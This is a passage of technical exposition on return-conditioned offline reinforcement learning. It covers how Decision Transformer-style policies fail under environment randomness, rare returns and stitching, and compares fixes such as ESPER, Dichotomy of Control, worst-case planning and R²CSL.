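An earlier version of the theorem wrongly stated that the policy needs to observe only the current state. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. An agent makes two choices, each either 0 or 1, and the first doesn't affect which state comes next. One goal covers the trajectories 00 and 11, and the other covers 01 and 10. The environment is deterministic, so the theorem's condition holds. But a policy with no memory of its first choice can't use it to make the second, so it misses the goal half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require memory of the whole history, though they report that policies without memory work well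 in practice.

### How much chance is too much

The theorem doesn't show how quickly performance declines when the environment is slightly random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound for this case. They consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and make three assumptions:

1. From every starting state s₁, the recorded agent achieves the requested return f(s₁) with a probability of at least α. This is *return coverage*.
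2. For each state and action, there is one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with a probability of at most ε.
3. The request is updated by subtracting each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the average return J(π) of the conditioned policy then satisfies

E[f(s₁)] − J(π) ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

If the user picks the right target, a similar bound, with 3 in place of 2, limits the gap to the best possible policy. When ε is zero, asking for the best achievable return from each starting state gives an optimal policy, even if the starting state is random.

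The important term is ε/α, where ε is the fraction of all episodes in which something unusual happens at a given step and α is the fraction that achieve the requested return. Up to ε/α of the successful episodes can involve such an event. The rarer the requested return, the more likely the episodes that achieved it were lucky.

The bound weakens quickly as episodes get longer. With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the policy falls short of the requested return by at most 1.2, out of a maximum return of 10. In an episode of 1,000 steps with the same α, the bound is not useful unless ε is below about 1 in 12,000.

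Brandfonbrener and colleagues use small examples to show that the dependence on ε and α can't be improved by more than a constant factor. In one, the recorded agent splits its choices equally between a sure reward of 1 − ε and a gamble that yields 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, the sure reward is 0.99. A user who asks for a return of 1 gets a policy that always gambles and averages 0.01, because only the gamble produced a return of 1. Asking for 0.99 would give a policy that always takes the sure reward.

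However, changing the target doesn't always help. In another of their examples, each arm of a two-armed bandit gives a reward of either 0 or 1, and the recorded agent rarely pulled the better arm. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| | Better arm | Worse arm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded pulls | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chance of paying 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Product for a target of 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Policy for a target of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
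| Policy for a target of 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The only returns in the data are 0 and 1. Asking for a return of 1 gives an average reward of 0.5, and asking for 0 gives about 0.11. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.9, and a value-based method would find that arm by averaging each arm's rewards.

Shrinking ε in this example makes the environment more predictable, but the policy still pulls each arm half the time, because the recorded agent also pulls the better arm less often. If instead the better arm keeps its 10% share while the noise falls to 0.01, the products are 0.099 and 0.009, and the policy pulls the better arm 92% of the time. The noise therefore has to be small compared with how often the recorded agent achieved the requested return, which a nearly deterministic environment doesn't guarantee.

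### A request treated as evidence about the world

In the gambling task, the likelihoods in the data are correct, and the policy goes wrong by multiplying them by the recorded agent's habits. The likelihoods can also be misleading if the recorded agent knew something that the new agent can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model learns from recordings of the expert's choices and results, but the recordings don't include the prize's location.

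The model predicts the expert perfectly. It gives each box even odds of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize. But if the model chooses a box itself by sampling from its prediction, it again predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it opens, although the true chance is one half. It treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, because the expert's choice always was such evidence in the recordings. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

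The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an *intervention*, written do(a), which means that something outside the recorded process set the action. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the action and o the observed result. The two ways of updating on them are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which describes how the expert's choice depended on the location. Without this factor, the odds stay even until the agent looks inside the box, so the agent can learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

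Ortega and colleagues also simulated a five-armed bandit in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They show three runs of 20 pulls for each way of updating. The conditioning agent tended to repeat its early choices and ended up mostly pulling a wrong arm in two of the three runs. The intervening agent explored more, and in all three runs most of its last five pulls were on the best arm. These results match what the formulas predict, though three runs are only an illustration.

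A requested return raises the same problem. In the recordings, a high return is evidence that conditions were favourable. At test time, the user sets the return token, which doesn't change the conditions. Ortega and colleagues conclude that conditioning on a desired goal or return gives false information about the hidden features of the task.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows this failure in a driving simulation where a controlled car follows another on a straight road. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last moment, and half the time it speeds away, with no advance sign of which it will do. The controlled car earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The highest returns in the data come from driving fast behind a car that didn't brake. When conditioned on the highest return in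 the dataset, a Decision Transformer drove as if the road ahead would stay clear, and it crashed every time the leading car braked.

In statistical terms, the return is a common effect of the action and chance. Across all episodes, driving fast is unrelated to what the leading car does, but among episodes with very high returns, it always coincides with the leading car speeding away. This correlation appears even when the recorded drivers had no hidden knowledge, so giving the new agent everything they could see doesn't remove it.

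More information does help with the error in the box example. Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion disappears if the agent can observe the hidden variable, and that it should be small if the observations are rich enough to reveal it. Otherwise, they propose training in which the agent acts, an expert shows what they would have done in that situation, and the agent learns from the expert's action. This isn't possible with a fixed dataset, because once the agent departs from the recorded actions, the data doesn't show what would have happened next. They leave this offline case open.

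Economists often face this problem. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that choices in observational data often correlate with unobserved causes of the outcome. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually avoided this by running their own simulators, but in offline learning they too have a fixed log and can't change how its actions were chosen.

### ESPER: asking for an average return

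One fix, based on Paster and colleagues' theorem, is to replace the return with a label that carries no information about luck. Their method, ESPER, does this in three steps.

First, a network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. Two other networks use the cluster as an input. One predicts the recorded actions, and the other predicts the next state from the history and the action. The clustering network minimises

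−β₁ log P(action | state, cluster) + β₂ log P(next state | history, action, cluster)

while the state predictor is trained to make the second probability as high as possible. The first term rewards clusters that reveal how the agent behaved. The second penalises clusters that help to predict what the environment did next. Without the first term, the clustering network could satisfy the second by putting every trajectory in the same cluster.

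Second, ESPER calculates the average return of each cluster. Third, it trains an otherwise ordinary Decision Transformer using these averages instead of the actual returns.

In the gambling task, a cluster may reveal which action the agent took but not whether the gamble won, and this changes the labels.

| Recorded episode | Actual return | ESPER's label |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, gamble won | 1 | −2.5 |
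| a₁, gamble lost | −6 | −2.5 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 |

Only a₂ now has the label 1, so a policy that is asked for 1 always takes it, however often the recorded agent gambled.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that when it should play in the rightmost column, it fails to do so 20% of the time. Half the data come from a near-perfect player and half from a player that always drops pieces in that column, relying on the opponent not to block. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it builds a tile worth 128. The data combine a trained expert's play with random play. In all three tasks, the average return can't exceed 1.

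| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER did best in both games. In 2048, return conditioning performed about as well with 5% of the data as with all 5 million frames.

The Connect Four result for return conditioning is uncertain. Paster and colleagues list 0.80 for the transformer but write in their discussion that return conditioning can't exceed 0.2. A simpler network scored 0.24, so the discussion may refer to that version. A rough calculation supports the higher figure. If the near-perfect player wins almost every game and the gambling player wins a fifth, then one sixth of the recorded wins come from gambling. A policy that copies this mix would gamble in a sixth of its games, lose four fifths of those, and average a return of about 0.73.

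During training, ESPER adds back parts of a factored agent. Its state predictor is a kind of world model, and the average return of a cluster is a kind of value estimate. At test time it uses neither, and a single network still maps the history and a number to an action. The number now means "behave in a way that earns this much on average", which an agent can do without controlling luck. The number still selects from the kinds of behaviour in the recordings, so a low target produces worse play.

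The simulation is deterministic in the nine locomotion datasets, so ESPER should put each trajectory in its own cluster and behave like ordinary return conditioning. It scored an average of 64.2 on them, compared with 62.7 for the Decision Transformer in the same experiments, so the extra steps do little harm.

Paster and colleagues acknowledge that ESPER can fail if the environment is too hard to predict, and that training networks against each other is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Many clusterings can also fit the same data, and some lead to better policies than others. In the gambling task, versions whose clusters still helped predict the outcome did worse, as the theorem implies.

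Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER combines clusters that happen to have the same average return. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, with equal average returns, the policy gets the same label for both and might start on one side and then switch. This is a weakness of using a single number as the label.

The other objection is that ESPER removes information about random transitions but not about random rewards. How much this matters depends on the clustering network's inputs. In Paster and colleagues' published pseudocode, these are only states and actions. Luck that affects the reward but not the states therefore can't influence the clusters, and the averages smooth it out.

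### Dichotomy of Control: choosing among predicted futures

Yang and colleagues' own method, Dichotomy of Control, also keeps information about luck out of the label, but it doesn't reduce the label to a number. A network summarises the future part of each recorded trajectory as a vector z, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history and z. The training problem is

minimise −Σₜ log π(aₜ | history, z)

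subject to MI(rₜ; z | history, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁; z | history, aₜ) = 0

where MI is the *mutual information*, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The vector z may therefore reveal what the agent is going to do, but nothing about the reward or the next state that isn't already predictable from the history and the action.

Networks can't enforce these constraints exactly, so the method replaces them with a penalty. Another network learns to distinguish rewards and next states that belong with a given z from those taken from elsewhere in the dataset. The more accurately it does this, the larger the penalty on the network that produces z.

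Using the policy requires two more networks. One predicts which values of z are likely from the starting state, and the other estimates the average return for each z. At the start of an episode, the program samples several values of z, picks the one with the highest estimated return and gives it to the policy.

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate for each z equals the average return the policy earns when conditioned on that z, a property they call consistency. The proof assumes that the constraints hold exactly, that the networks fit perfectly and that the data reflect the environment's true probabilities. Like the proof by Paster and colleagues, it works by multiplying out the trajectory probabilities. The result also holds for policies without memory if the environment's rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action, because it concerns average returns and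 doesn't require the policy to reproduce particular trajectories.

Consistency makes the forecasts accurate, but the policy can still be poor. For example, a z that is the same for every trajectory meets both constraints, but conditioning on it gives plain behaviour cloning, whose average return it predicts correctly. To do better than behaviour cloning, z has to separate good recorded behaviour from bad.

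Yang and colleagues tested Dichotomy of Control on the two-armed bandit that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had used to show that no target helps. They varied the better arm's share of the recorded pulls from 0.1 to 0.5. Return conditioning chose each arm half the time throughout, and so did cloning only the pulls that paid 1. With 1,000 recorded pulls, Dichotomy of Control came close to always choosing the better arm, because its constraints prevent z from revealing the reward once the arm is known. This means z can usefully record only which arm the agent pulled, so the estimated returns for z's two values are the arms' average rewards.

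FrozenLake is a small grid in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. Yang and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories from a trained agent with a share of its actions replaced by random ones. They compared the Decision Transformer with their own method, Dichotomy of Control. When 30% of the actions were random, the two did about equally well. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control was better at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, it still performed reasonably, while the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain cloning. This pattern agrees with the gambling calculation, in which conditioning does more damage when the recorded agent often chose badly.

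Dichotomy of Control also added noise to simulated robots and reported gains over the Decision Transformer, most clearly on harder robots such as the humanoid. These gains are weaker evidence than the FrozenLake results because the Decision Transformer received one fixed target for each robot, such as 6,000 for HalfCheetah, whereas Dichotomy of Control selected its own z. A poorly chosen target could explain some of the difference. That explanation is less plausible in FrozenLake, where an episode either succeeds or fails and success is the obvious target.

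This method restores more of a factored agent than ESPER does, because it separately estimates how good each candidate is and compares candidates before acting. But it compares them only once, at the start, and only among kinds of behaviour that the recorded agents already showed. Yang and colleagues say the method doesn't solve stitching, which means combining good parts of different trajectories. The selection step also tends to favour candidates whose returns the network overestimates, a risk the theorem excludes by assuming perfect estimates.

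The user also can no longer enter a target return, because the program always picks the z with the highest estimated return. It could instead pick the z whose estimate is closest to a number the user enters, but the published procedure doesn't do this.

### Separate models for the driver and the traffic

The Trajectory Transformer's search can favour a plan because of a lucky event, as the jamming door example showed. Villaflor and colleagues give an example with a single choice between two actions. Action a₁ leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and a₂ leads to 6 or 4. The search takes a₁ because it might lead to 10, although the average reward is 0 for a₁ and 5 for a₂.

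Villaflor and colleagues train two separate models to stop the search from choosing the environment's response along with the agent's action. Each has an encoder that compresses a recorded trajectory into up to four binary codes, and a decoder that uses those codes to make predictions. The policy model predicts the car's actions, and its codes are meant to capture a driving intention, such as following closely or keeping a distance. The world model predicts the next state, the reward and the later return, and its codes are meant to capture what others on the road will do.

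Four binary codes have 16 possible settings, so there are at most 256 pairs of a driving intention and a traffic response. For each pair, the program alternates between the two models to predict a whole trajectory and its return. It then selects the driving intention i according to

maxᵢ minⱼ Rᵢⱼ

where Rᵢⱼ is the predicted return when the traffic responds in way j. The agent assumes the worst response to each intention and picks the intention that does best under that assumption. It carries out the first action and repeats the calculation at the next step. In the example above, the worst results are −10 for a₁ and 4 for a₂, so it takes a₂.

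The table compares this planner with other methods on the straight road and on two benchmarks in CARLA, a driving simulator. NoCrash tests driving in dense traffic in a town that wasn't in the training data. Leaderboard adds harder manoeuvres such as changing lanes, and its score takes into account the share of the route completed, collisions and traffic violations.

| Method | Straight road, return | NoCrash, % of routes completed | Leaderboard, score |
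|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 78.5 | 96.3 | 68.5 |
| Decision Transformer, highest target in data | 28.5 | 92.0 | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned target | 73.4 | 96.0 | 70.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 89.0 | 55.7 |
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 95.3 | 51.7 |
| IQL | – | 99.0 | 66.5 |

On the straight road, the planner almost matched the best controller in the data, which scored 78.6. The CARLA results are less clear. IQL, which has no sequence model, did best on NoCrash, and the Decision Transformer with a tuned target did best on Leaderboard. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Still, the planner didn't require finding a good target. Villaflor and colleagues describe the best targets as quite arbitrary and hard to guess without trying them in the environment, where a bad target can cause a crash.

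Yang and colleagues object that the codes can still contain information about luck. Both encoders receive the whole trajectory, including what the other cars did, and training only weakly penalizes the information in the codes. A driving code could therefore come to mean "drive fast behind a car that doesn't brake", which the agent can't bring about by itself. The planner reduces this danger by testing every driving code against every traffic code. But this protection depends on the world model predicting what happens when the agent drives fast behind a braking car, and there may be few recordings of that.

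Planning for the worst case also has a drawback that the driving tests don't measure. The planner would choose a guaranteed return of 4 over an action that returns 10 with probability 0.99 and 3 otherwise, because it ignores how likely each response is. That may be sensible when the bad outcome is a collision, but it gives up a lot of return in tasks where occasional bad luck does little harm.

This repair comes closest of the three to a factored agent. It has a world model, predicted returns that score each possibility, and a search over the agent's own options that no longer chooses the traffic's response. It has no target input. The agent always maximises the worst predicted return, which depends on the reward recorded in the data. Giving the car a different objective would require new reward and return predictions, but the predictions of how traffic moves could stay the same.

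## Asking for more than the data contain

Even in a deterministic environment, a return-conditioned policy can't achieve every return it is asked for. A perfectly fitted policy can achieve a return that the recorded agent sometimes got, but the agent may have got it only once in billions of episodes. A high return can also be missing from the data altogether, even though the recordings contain every step needed to earn it.

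### Why rare returns are hard to learn

With unlimited data from a deterministic environment, return coverage, the probability of the requested return under the behaviour policy, only has to be above zero. With limited data its size matters, because few examples show the network what to do when the requested return is rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the cost:

J(π_f) − J(π̂_f) ≤ (C/α) H² √(2L)

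Here π_f is the ideal policy for the requested returns f, π̂_f is the trained one, and H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. C is the largest ratio between how often π_f and the recorded agent visit a state, and α is the lowest return coverage in any state. L is the network's average prediction error, measured by how far its action probabilities diverge from the ideal ones.

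The bound divides by α because training averages errors over all returns. Suppose the requested return makes up 0.1% of the examples. A network with an error of 0.1 on those examples and none on the rest has an average error of 0.0001, so training looks successful even though the network is wrong about the requested return.

With 10 steps, C = 1 and α = 0.1, the guarantee keeps the shortfall within 1, out of a maximum return of 10, only if the average error is at most 0.0000005. Halving the part of the bound that depends on sample size takes 16 times as many examples. A network may do better than the bound if what it learns from low returns carries over to high ones.

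### An exponential number of episodes

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a deterministic environment with four states to show how small return coverage can get. At s₁, action a₁ leads to s₂, where the agent can earn 1 per step by repeating a₁. Action a₂ leads to s₃, where repeating a₁ earns only 0.5 per step. Leaving either loop leads to a state with no further reward. The recorded agent chooses each action with equal probability at s₁, but it takes a₁ with probability 0.1 in s₂ and 0.5 in s₃.

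The best plan is to take a₁ at s₁ and stay in s₂. The table shows what a policy conditioned on earning at least a given amount does at s₁ when H = 20.

| Return requested, at least | Episodes that take a₁ and earn it | Episodes that take a₂ and earn it | Chance that the policy takes a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12.5% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.78% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 in 20 billion | none | 1.00 |

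Requesting a higher return makes the policy worse until the request exceeds any return available from s₃. The policy also favours a₂ when the request is exactly 1, 3 or 5. It favours a₁ when the request is 0, but then it leaves s₂ at once and earns nothing.

The network needs on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes of H steps to learn the right action from a high return, or about 10 billion episodes for 20 steps and 10²⁰ for 40. Cloning only the best episodes has the same problem, because nearly all of them start with a₂.

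Dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind value-based methods, needs only the individual transitions. One episode in 20 contains a transition in which repeating a₁ in s₂ earns 1 and leads back to s₂. From this transition, a value-based method can calculate that staying in s₂ is worth 1 with one step left, 2 with two steps left and 19 with nineteen. The same calculation gives 9.5 for s₃, so the method picks a₁ at s₁. The method must treat s₂ as the same state at every time step, because long stays in s₂ are as rare in its data as in any other method's.

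A navigation experiment shows the same weakness in trained networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded random walks that drifted towards the top right of a plane with a goal region in the centre, then scored them with three reward functions. The first gives a reward of 1 inside the goal and gradually less with distance from it. RvS and the Decision Transformer did well with this reward, though not as well as IQL. Both did worse when only the goal earned a reward.

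The third function adds a penalty of 1 per step in a ring around the goal. The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring than in the goal and ends with a negative return. Neither return-conditioned method learned to earn a positive return. Only the scoring had changed, so the recorded movements contained enough information to reach the goal in all three cases.

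### Combining parts of two trajectories

Two recordings that cross at a junction M are enough to show why stitching is hard for a return-conditioned policy:

- A → M → X, with a return of 0
- B → M → Y, with a return of 10

An agent that starts at A could earn 10 by going to M and then Y, but the only return recorded from A is 0. A request for 10 at A therefore has no matching example, and a request for 0 takes the agent to M and then X.

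A value function finds the better route because it learns from single steps. The second recording shows that M can be worth 10, and the first shows that A leads to M, so A can be worth 10 too. The return-to-go at A, by contrast, reflects only how the first recording ended.

Raising the request to 10 once the agent reaches M would help a network that sees only the current state, because the second recording pairs M with a return of 10. It may not help a Decision Transformer, whose input still includes A, because no recording has A, then M, then a return of 10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a similar example in which the recorded agent also leaves the starting state for a dead end half the time. Both moves out of the starting state have a return of 0, so no request makes the policy choose the correct one more than half the time.

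A walled version of the navigation task tested whether a large network could still extrapolate to the missing combination. Some recordings began at the agent's starting point and moved up past the route to the goal. Others began on the left and went to the goal. RvS combined the two almost as well as the value-based methods did, but the Decision Transformer failed completely because its history indicated which kind of recording it was in.

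RvS also failed after recordings that went right from the starting point were added to the data. Its earlier success therefore had little to do with the requested return. The request matched nothing in the data at the starting point, so the network had followed the most common recorded behaviour there, which happened to lead towards the goal.

### Choosing a new target at every step

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce R²CSL, which trains the policy as usual but changes how the program sets the target. At every step, the program sets the target to the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state, instead of subtracting each reward from the original target.

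Their worked example has one state, three stages and three recordings, each repeating a single action. Each cell gives the reward, with the return-to-go in brackets.

| Recording | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ throughout | 70 (80) | 0 (10) | 10 (10) |
| a₂ throughout | 65 (81) | 15 (16) | 1 (1) |
| a₃ throughout | 40 (75) | 20 (35) | 15 (15) |

With the usual method of subtracting each reward from the target, the best initial target is 81. The policy takes a₂ and earns 65, which leaves 16, and then earns 15, which leaves 1. It repeats the second recording and earns 81 in total. R²CSL also starts with a₂, but its target is 35 at stage 2 and 15 at stage 3, so it takes a₃ at both stages and earns 65 + 20 + 15 = 100.

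This still isn't the best combination. Taking a₁ first and then a₃ twice would earn 105. R²CSL misses it because the label of 80 for a₁ includes the poor continuation in that recording. Liu and colleagues therefore also propose relabelling the data, working back from the last stage:

new gₕ = max(rₕ + f(sₕ₊₁), rₕ + new gₕ₊₁)

Here g is the return label, r the reward, and f(s) the highest label at state s before the pass. In the example, the stage 1 labels become 105, 100 and 75, and the policy now starts with a₁.

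In a deterministic environment with unlimited data, R²CSL without relabelling provably does at least as well as any policy that uses the standard subtraction. After H − 1 passes of relabelling, it matches the best policy that uses only actions the recorded agent sometimes took in each state. According to the proof, repeated relabelling in this setting is exactly dynamic programming, and each label becomes the value of its action. The stronger guarantee therefore comes from computing a value function and using it as the return label.

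The guarantee for limited data still divides by return coverage, so the basic version of R²CSL doesn't solve the four-state problem. In 1,000 episodes, the highest return would typically be 2 or 3 after a₁ and about 4.5 after a₂, so the highest recorded return at s₁ would still come from a₂.

### What the new targets achieve

When there are too many states to look up the highest return, a second network has to estimate it. Liu and colleagues compare two ways to train this network, both using a setting α between 0 and 1 to favour high returns. *Quantile regression* penalises the size of each error, while *expectile regression* penalises its square. If the recorded returns are 10, 16 and 35 in equal shares, quantile regression with α = 0.9 gives 35. Expectile regression with the same α gives 31, a return that never occurred.

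α has to be higher when good returns are rarer. In a small maze where 10% of the recordings showed the way to the goal, R²CSL combined trajectories successfully at α = 0.95 but not at 0.85. When only 1% showed the way, it needed α = 0.99. The user therefore has to choose α instead of a target, and the right α depends on return coverage, which the user may not know.

Liu and colleagues compared R²CSL with RvS at three fixed targets on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets. A target of 0 is a random policy's return, and 1 is an expert's. The table shows each method's scores averaged over the three simulated bodies, with R²CSL using quantile regression at α = 0.99.

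| Data | RvS, target 0.7 | RvS, target 0.9 | RvS, target 1.1 | R²CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55.4 | 52.3 | 44.3 | 55.6 |
| Medium-replay | 36.3 | 36.8 | 22.0 | 45.6 |
| Medium-expert | 71.8 | 85.5 | 101.3 | 99.4 |
| All nine datasets | 54.5 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 66.9 |

R²CSL beats every fixed target on average, but most of its lead comes from avoiding bad targets. With the best of the three targets for each dataset, RvS would average 65.2, and Emmons and colleagues had reported 71.7 for RvS with tuned targets. These scores are therefore good evidence that the program can set a sensible target without trials in the environment, but weak evidence of stitching.

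AntMaze tests stitching more directly because few of its recordings cover the whole route. On the two medium-sized mazes, the RvS version of R²CSL scored at most 0.5 out of 100 and the Decision Transformer version at most 3.4. Liu and colleagues also built a version that uses a learned Q-function, which estimates the value of state–action pairs, in policy training. It scored about 50 on one of these mazes, compared with about 3 without the Q-function. Choosing the highest recorded return at each step evidently isn't enough for this task.

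### How much of a value function comes back

Other methods also give the network better targets, using different amounts of value learning. Yamagata and colleagues' Q-learning Decision Transformer first learns an optimal Q-function from the data. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method then replaces the recorded returns with labels based on this function and trains a Decision Transformer on the relabeled data. In the junction example, the step from A to M would get a label of 10 instead of 0, so a request for 10 at A would have a matching example.

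This reintroduces a complete value function, but only before the policy is trained. At test time, the network still maps a history and a number to an action, but the number now refers to the return that good later choices could achieve. Any errors in the Q-function become errors in the labels.

Wu and colleagues' Elastic Decision Transformer changes how much history the network receives. Dropping earlier steps can remove evidence that the agent is on a poor trajectory. At the junction, a network that no longer receives A can treat M as part of the second recording and continue to Y. The method also uses expectile regression to estimate high returns that the data support.

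Such an estimate partly serves as a value function, because it predicts how well the agent could do from here. But it is fitted to complete recorded returns, so shortening the history at M gives the agent no indication at A that M is worth reaching. If the recorded agent usually left A in another direction, the shorter history would come too late to affect the choice at A.

| Method | Source of the target | Value learning |
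|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | User's request minus rewards received | None |
| Elastic Decision Transformer | Estimated high return, with adjustable history | Predicts recorded returns |
| R²CSL | Highest return recorded from the current state | Predicts recorded returns |
| R²CSL with repeated relabelling | Highest relabelled return | Computes a value function through the labels |
| Q-learning Decision Transformer | Request on the scale of the relabelled returns | Learns a Q-function before training the policy |

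Choosing a new high target at each step goes back to 2021. In the graph demonstration by Chen and colleagues, the model generated a new high return at every node, and some of its routes combined pieces of different random walks. These routes therefore don't show that an ordinary Decision Transformer, given one target return at the start, can stitch pieces together in this way.

### Targets above every recorded return

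A user can also enter a target return higher than any in the data and hope that the network generalises. Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and reported some success with targets above the best recorded episode's return on certain Atari games, such as Seaquest. They concluded that the Decision Transformer can sometimes extrapolate.

The Decision Transformer barely beat random play on Seaquest, so the game is weak evidence for exceptional performance. An agent can also beat every recorded episode without learning a new skill if it plays each part of a long game about as well as the recorded agent did in its better stretches.

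Rawat describes such a target as an extrapolation request that the training objective doesn't constrain, and experiments have found several outcomes.

When the target return exceeds what the data contain, the agent's behaviour may saturate, so that raising the target further does not change it. This happened with Zheng and colleagues' Hopper agent after online training. When behaviour saturates, an excessive target does little harm.

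Performance can also drop sharply, as the RvS scores at a target of 1.1 show on the medium and medium-replay data. That target is probably above every return in these datasets, because it exceeds what an expert usually achieves. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the score fell from 43.1 at a target of 0.7 to 25.5 at 1.1, well below the score of about 43 that plain behaviour cloning gets with no target. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the score fell from 15.2 to 5.2.

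The same target of 1.1 gave the best results on the medium-expert data, where half the recordings come from an expert and the training returns include values close to 1.1. Whether a target produces expert behaviour or a collapse therefore depends on which returns are in the data, so a user can't tell from the number alone.

A high target can hurt performance even when it does not exceed the highest recorded return. Rawat simulated a retailer that prices perishable stock over 20 periods, and set the target return close to what the optimal policy earns on average. When the recorded prices mostly followed a sensible rule, the Decision Transformer and RvS earned about as much as plain cloning. When the recorded prices were nearly random, these two methods earned 86% of the optimum, while plain cloning still earned at least 95%. Rawat attributes the drop to a lack of recorded behaviour that matched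 the target. Demand in this simulation is random, so lucky episodes may also have contributed.

### Missing data or the wrong interface

Some of these failures would affect any offline method. If a necessary action never appears in the data, a model can't learn what it does from a return token or a value function. Rawat describes a proof by Zanette that uses a branching tree in which the best path ends at one leaf. A dataset that misses this leaf contains no information about which way to turn at the root. Offline learning can then require a number of samples that grows as 2^H, while an agent that can explore needs far fewer. Relabelling can't help either, since it only combines recorded transitions.

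The interface is at fault when the recordings contain the necessary transitions but the network fails to use them whatever return is requested. This happens in the four-state environment, at the junction and in the navigation task with the penalty ring. Training a value-based method on the same data can help tell the two kinds of failure apart. If it succeeds, the data were sufficient, but a failure is less informative because value-based methods can also fail on sufficient data.

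One such problem is that methods that learn from single transitions need enough of them. On a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods they tested. The value-based methods' performance recovered on a similar dataset of 5,000 expert trajectories. In Rawat's pricing simulation, a basic value-based method with no protection against overestimated actions earned only 25% of the optimum, while plain cloning earned 97% from the same data.

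In the three-stage example, both methods also fail in a way that better returns wouldn't reveal. A user who wants a return of exactly 90 could get it from a₂, a₂ and a₁, which earn 65, 15 and 10. A planner with access to the recorded rewards could find this sequence. A standard return-conditioned policy has no example with a return of 90, while R²CSL overshoots to 100 or 105 because it always aims for the highest return it can find. The third test for a goal slot concerns requests outside the data. The standard model fails it even though the data contain everything needed to meet the request, and R²CSL no longer lets the user make the request.

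## How closely behaviour follows the requested return

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested whether the target affects what the agent does, since even a target well within the recorded returns may have little effect. They ran Decision Transformers at many targets, using four Atari games and the medium-replay datasets for the simulated bodies, and plotted achieved returns against requested ones. The two were highly correlated on every task, and in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker the achieved returns almost matched the requests.

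The test was favourable, though, because a medium-replay dataset contains an agent's training history and so includes behaviour at many levels of return. Chen and colleagues also don't report the size of the errors, which can be large even when the correlation is high.

### Measuring the error

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, measured the average distance between the requested and achieved returns:

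E[ |target return − achieved return| ]

They used the four Atari games and three datasets for each of four simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and the four-legged Ant. For each dataset, they spaced seven targets evenly between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns, then rescaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100. On this scale, an agent that ignored the target and always achieved a return of 50 would have an average error of 28.6.

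The table shows the errors of the ordinary Decision Transformer and of their modified network, averaged over the four bodies.

| Data | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

The medium-replay results are broadly consistent with the 2021 test, since the Decision Transformer's errors were only 7.2 on HalfCheetah and 8.1 on Walker. But on the medium datasets, it did no better on average than an agent that ignores the requested return. A single policy produced each of these datasets, so differences in return probably reflect chance more than different ways of behaving, and the target has few distinct behaviours to select between. The modified network only reduced the error on HalfCheetah's medium data from 36.9 to 36.3.

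On Atari, the average error fell from 67.2 to 21.0. Much of this improvement comes from Qbert, where the Decision Transformer's error was 184, with a standard error of 137 over three training runs. Without Qbert, the average fell from 28.2 to 14.4. In their results section, Tanaka and colleagues report overall reductions of 44.6% for the simulated bodies and 65.5% for Atari. Their introduction gives different percentages, which don't match their tables.

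They also tracked the return token during Ant episodes. The token should end close to zero if the agent's return matches the request. For every target, it fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero. The agent kept earning reward at about the same rate after it had reached the requested return.

### Giving the return its own path

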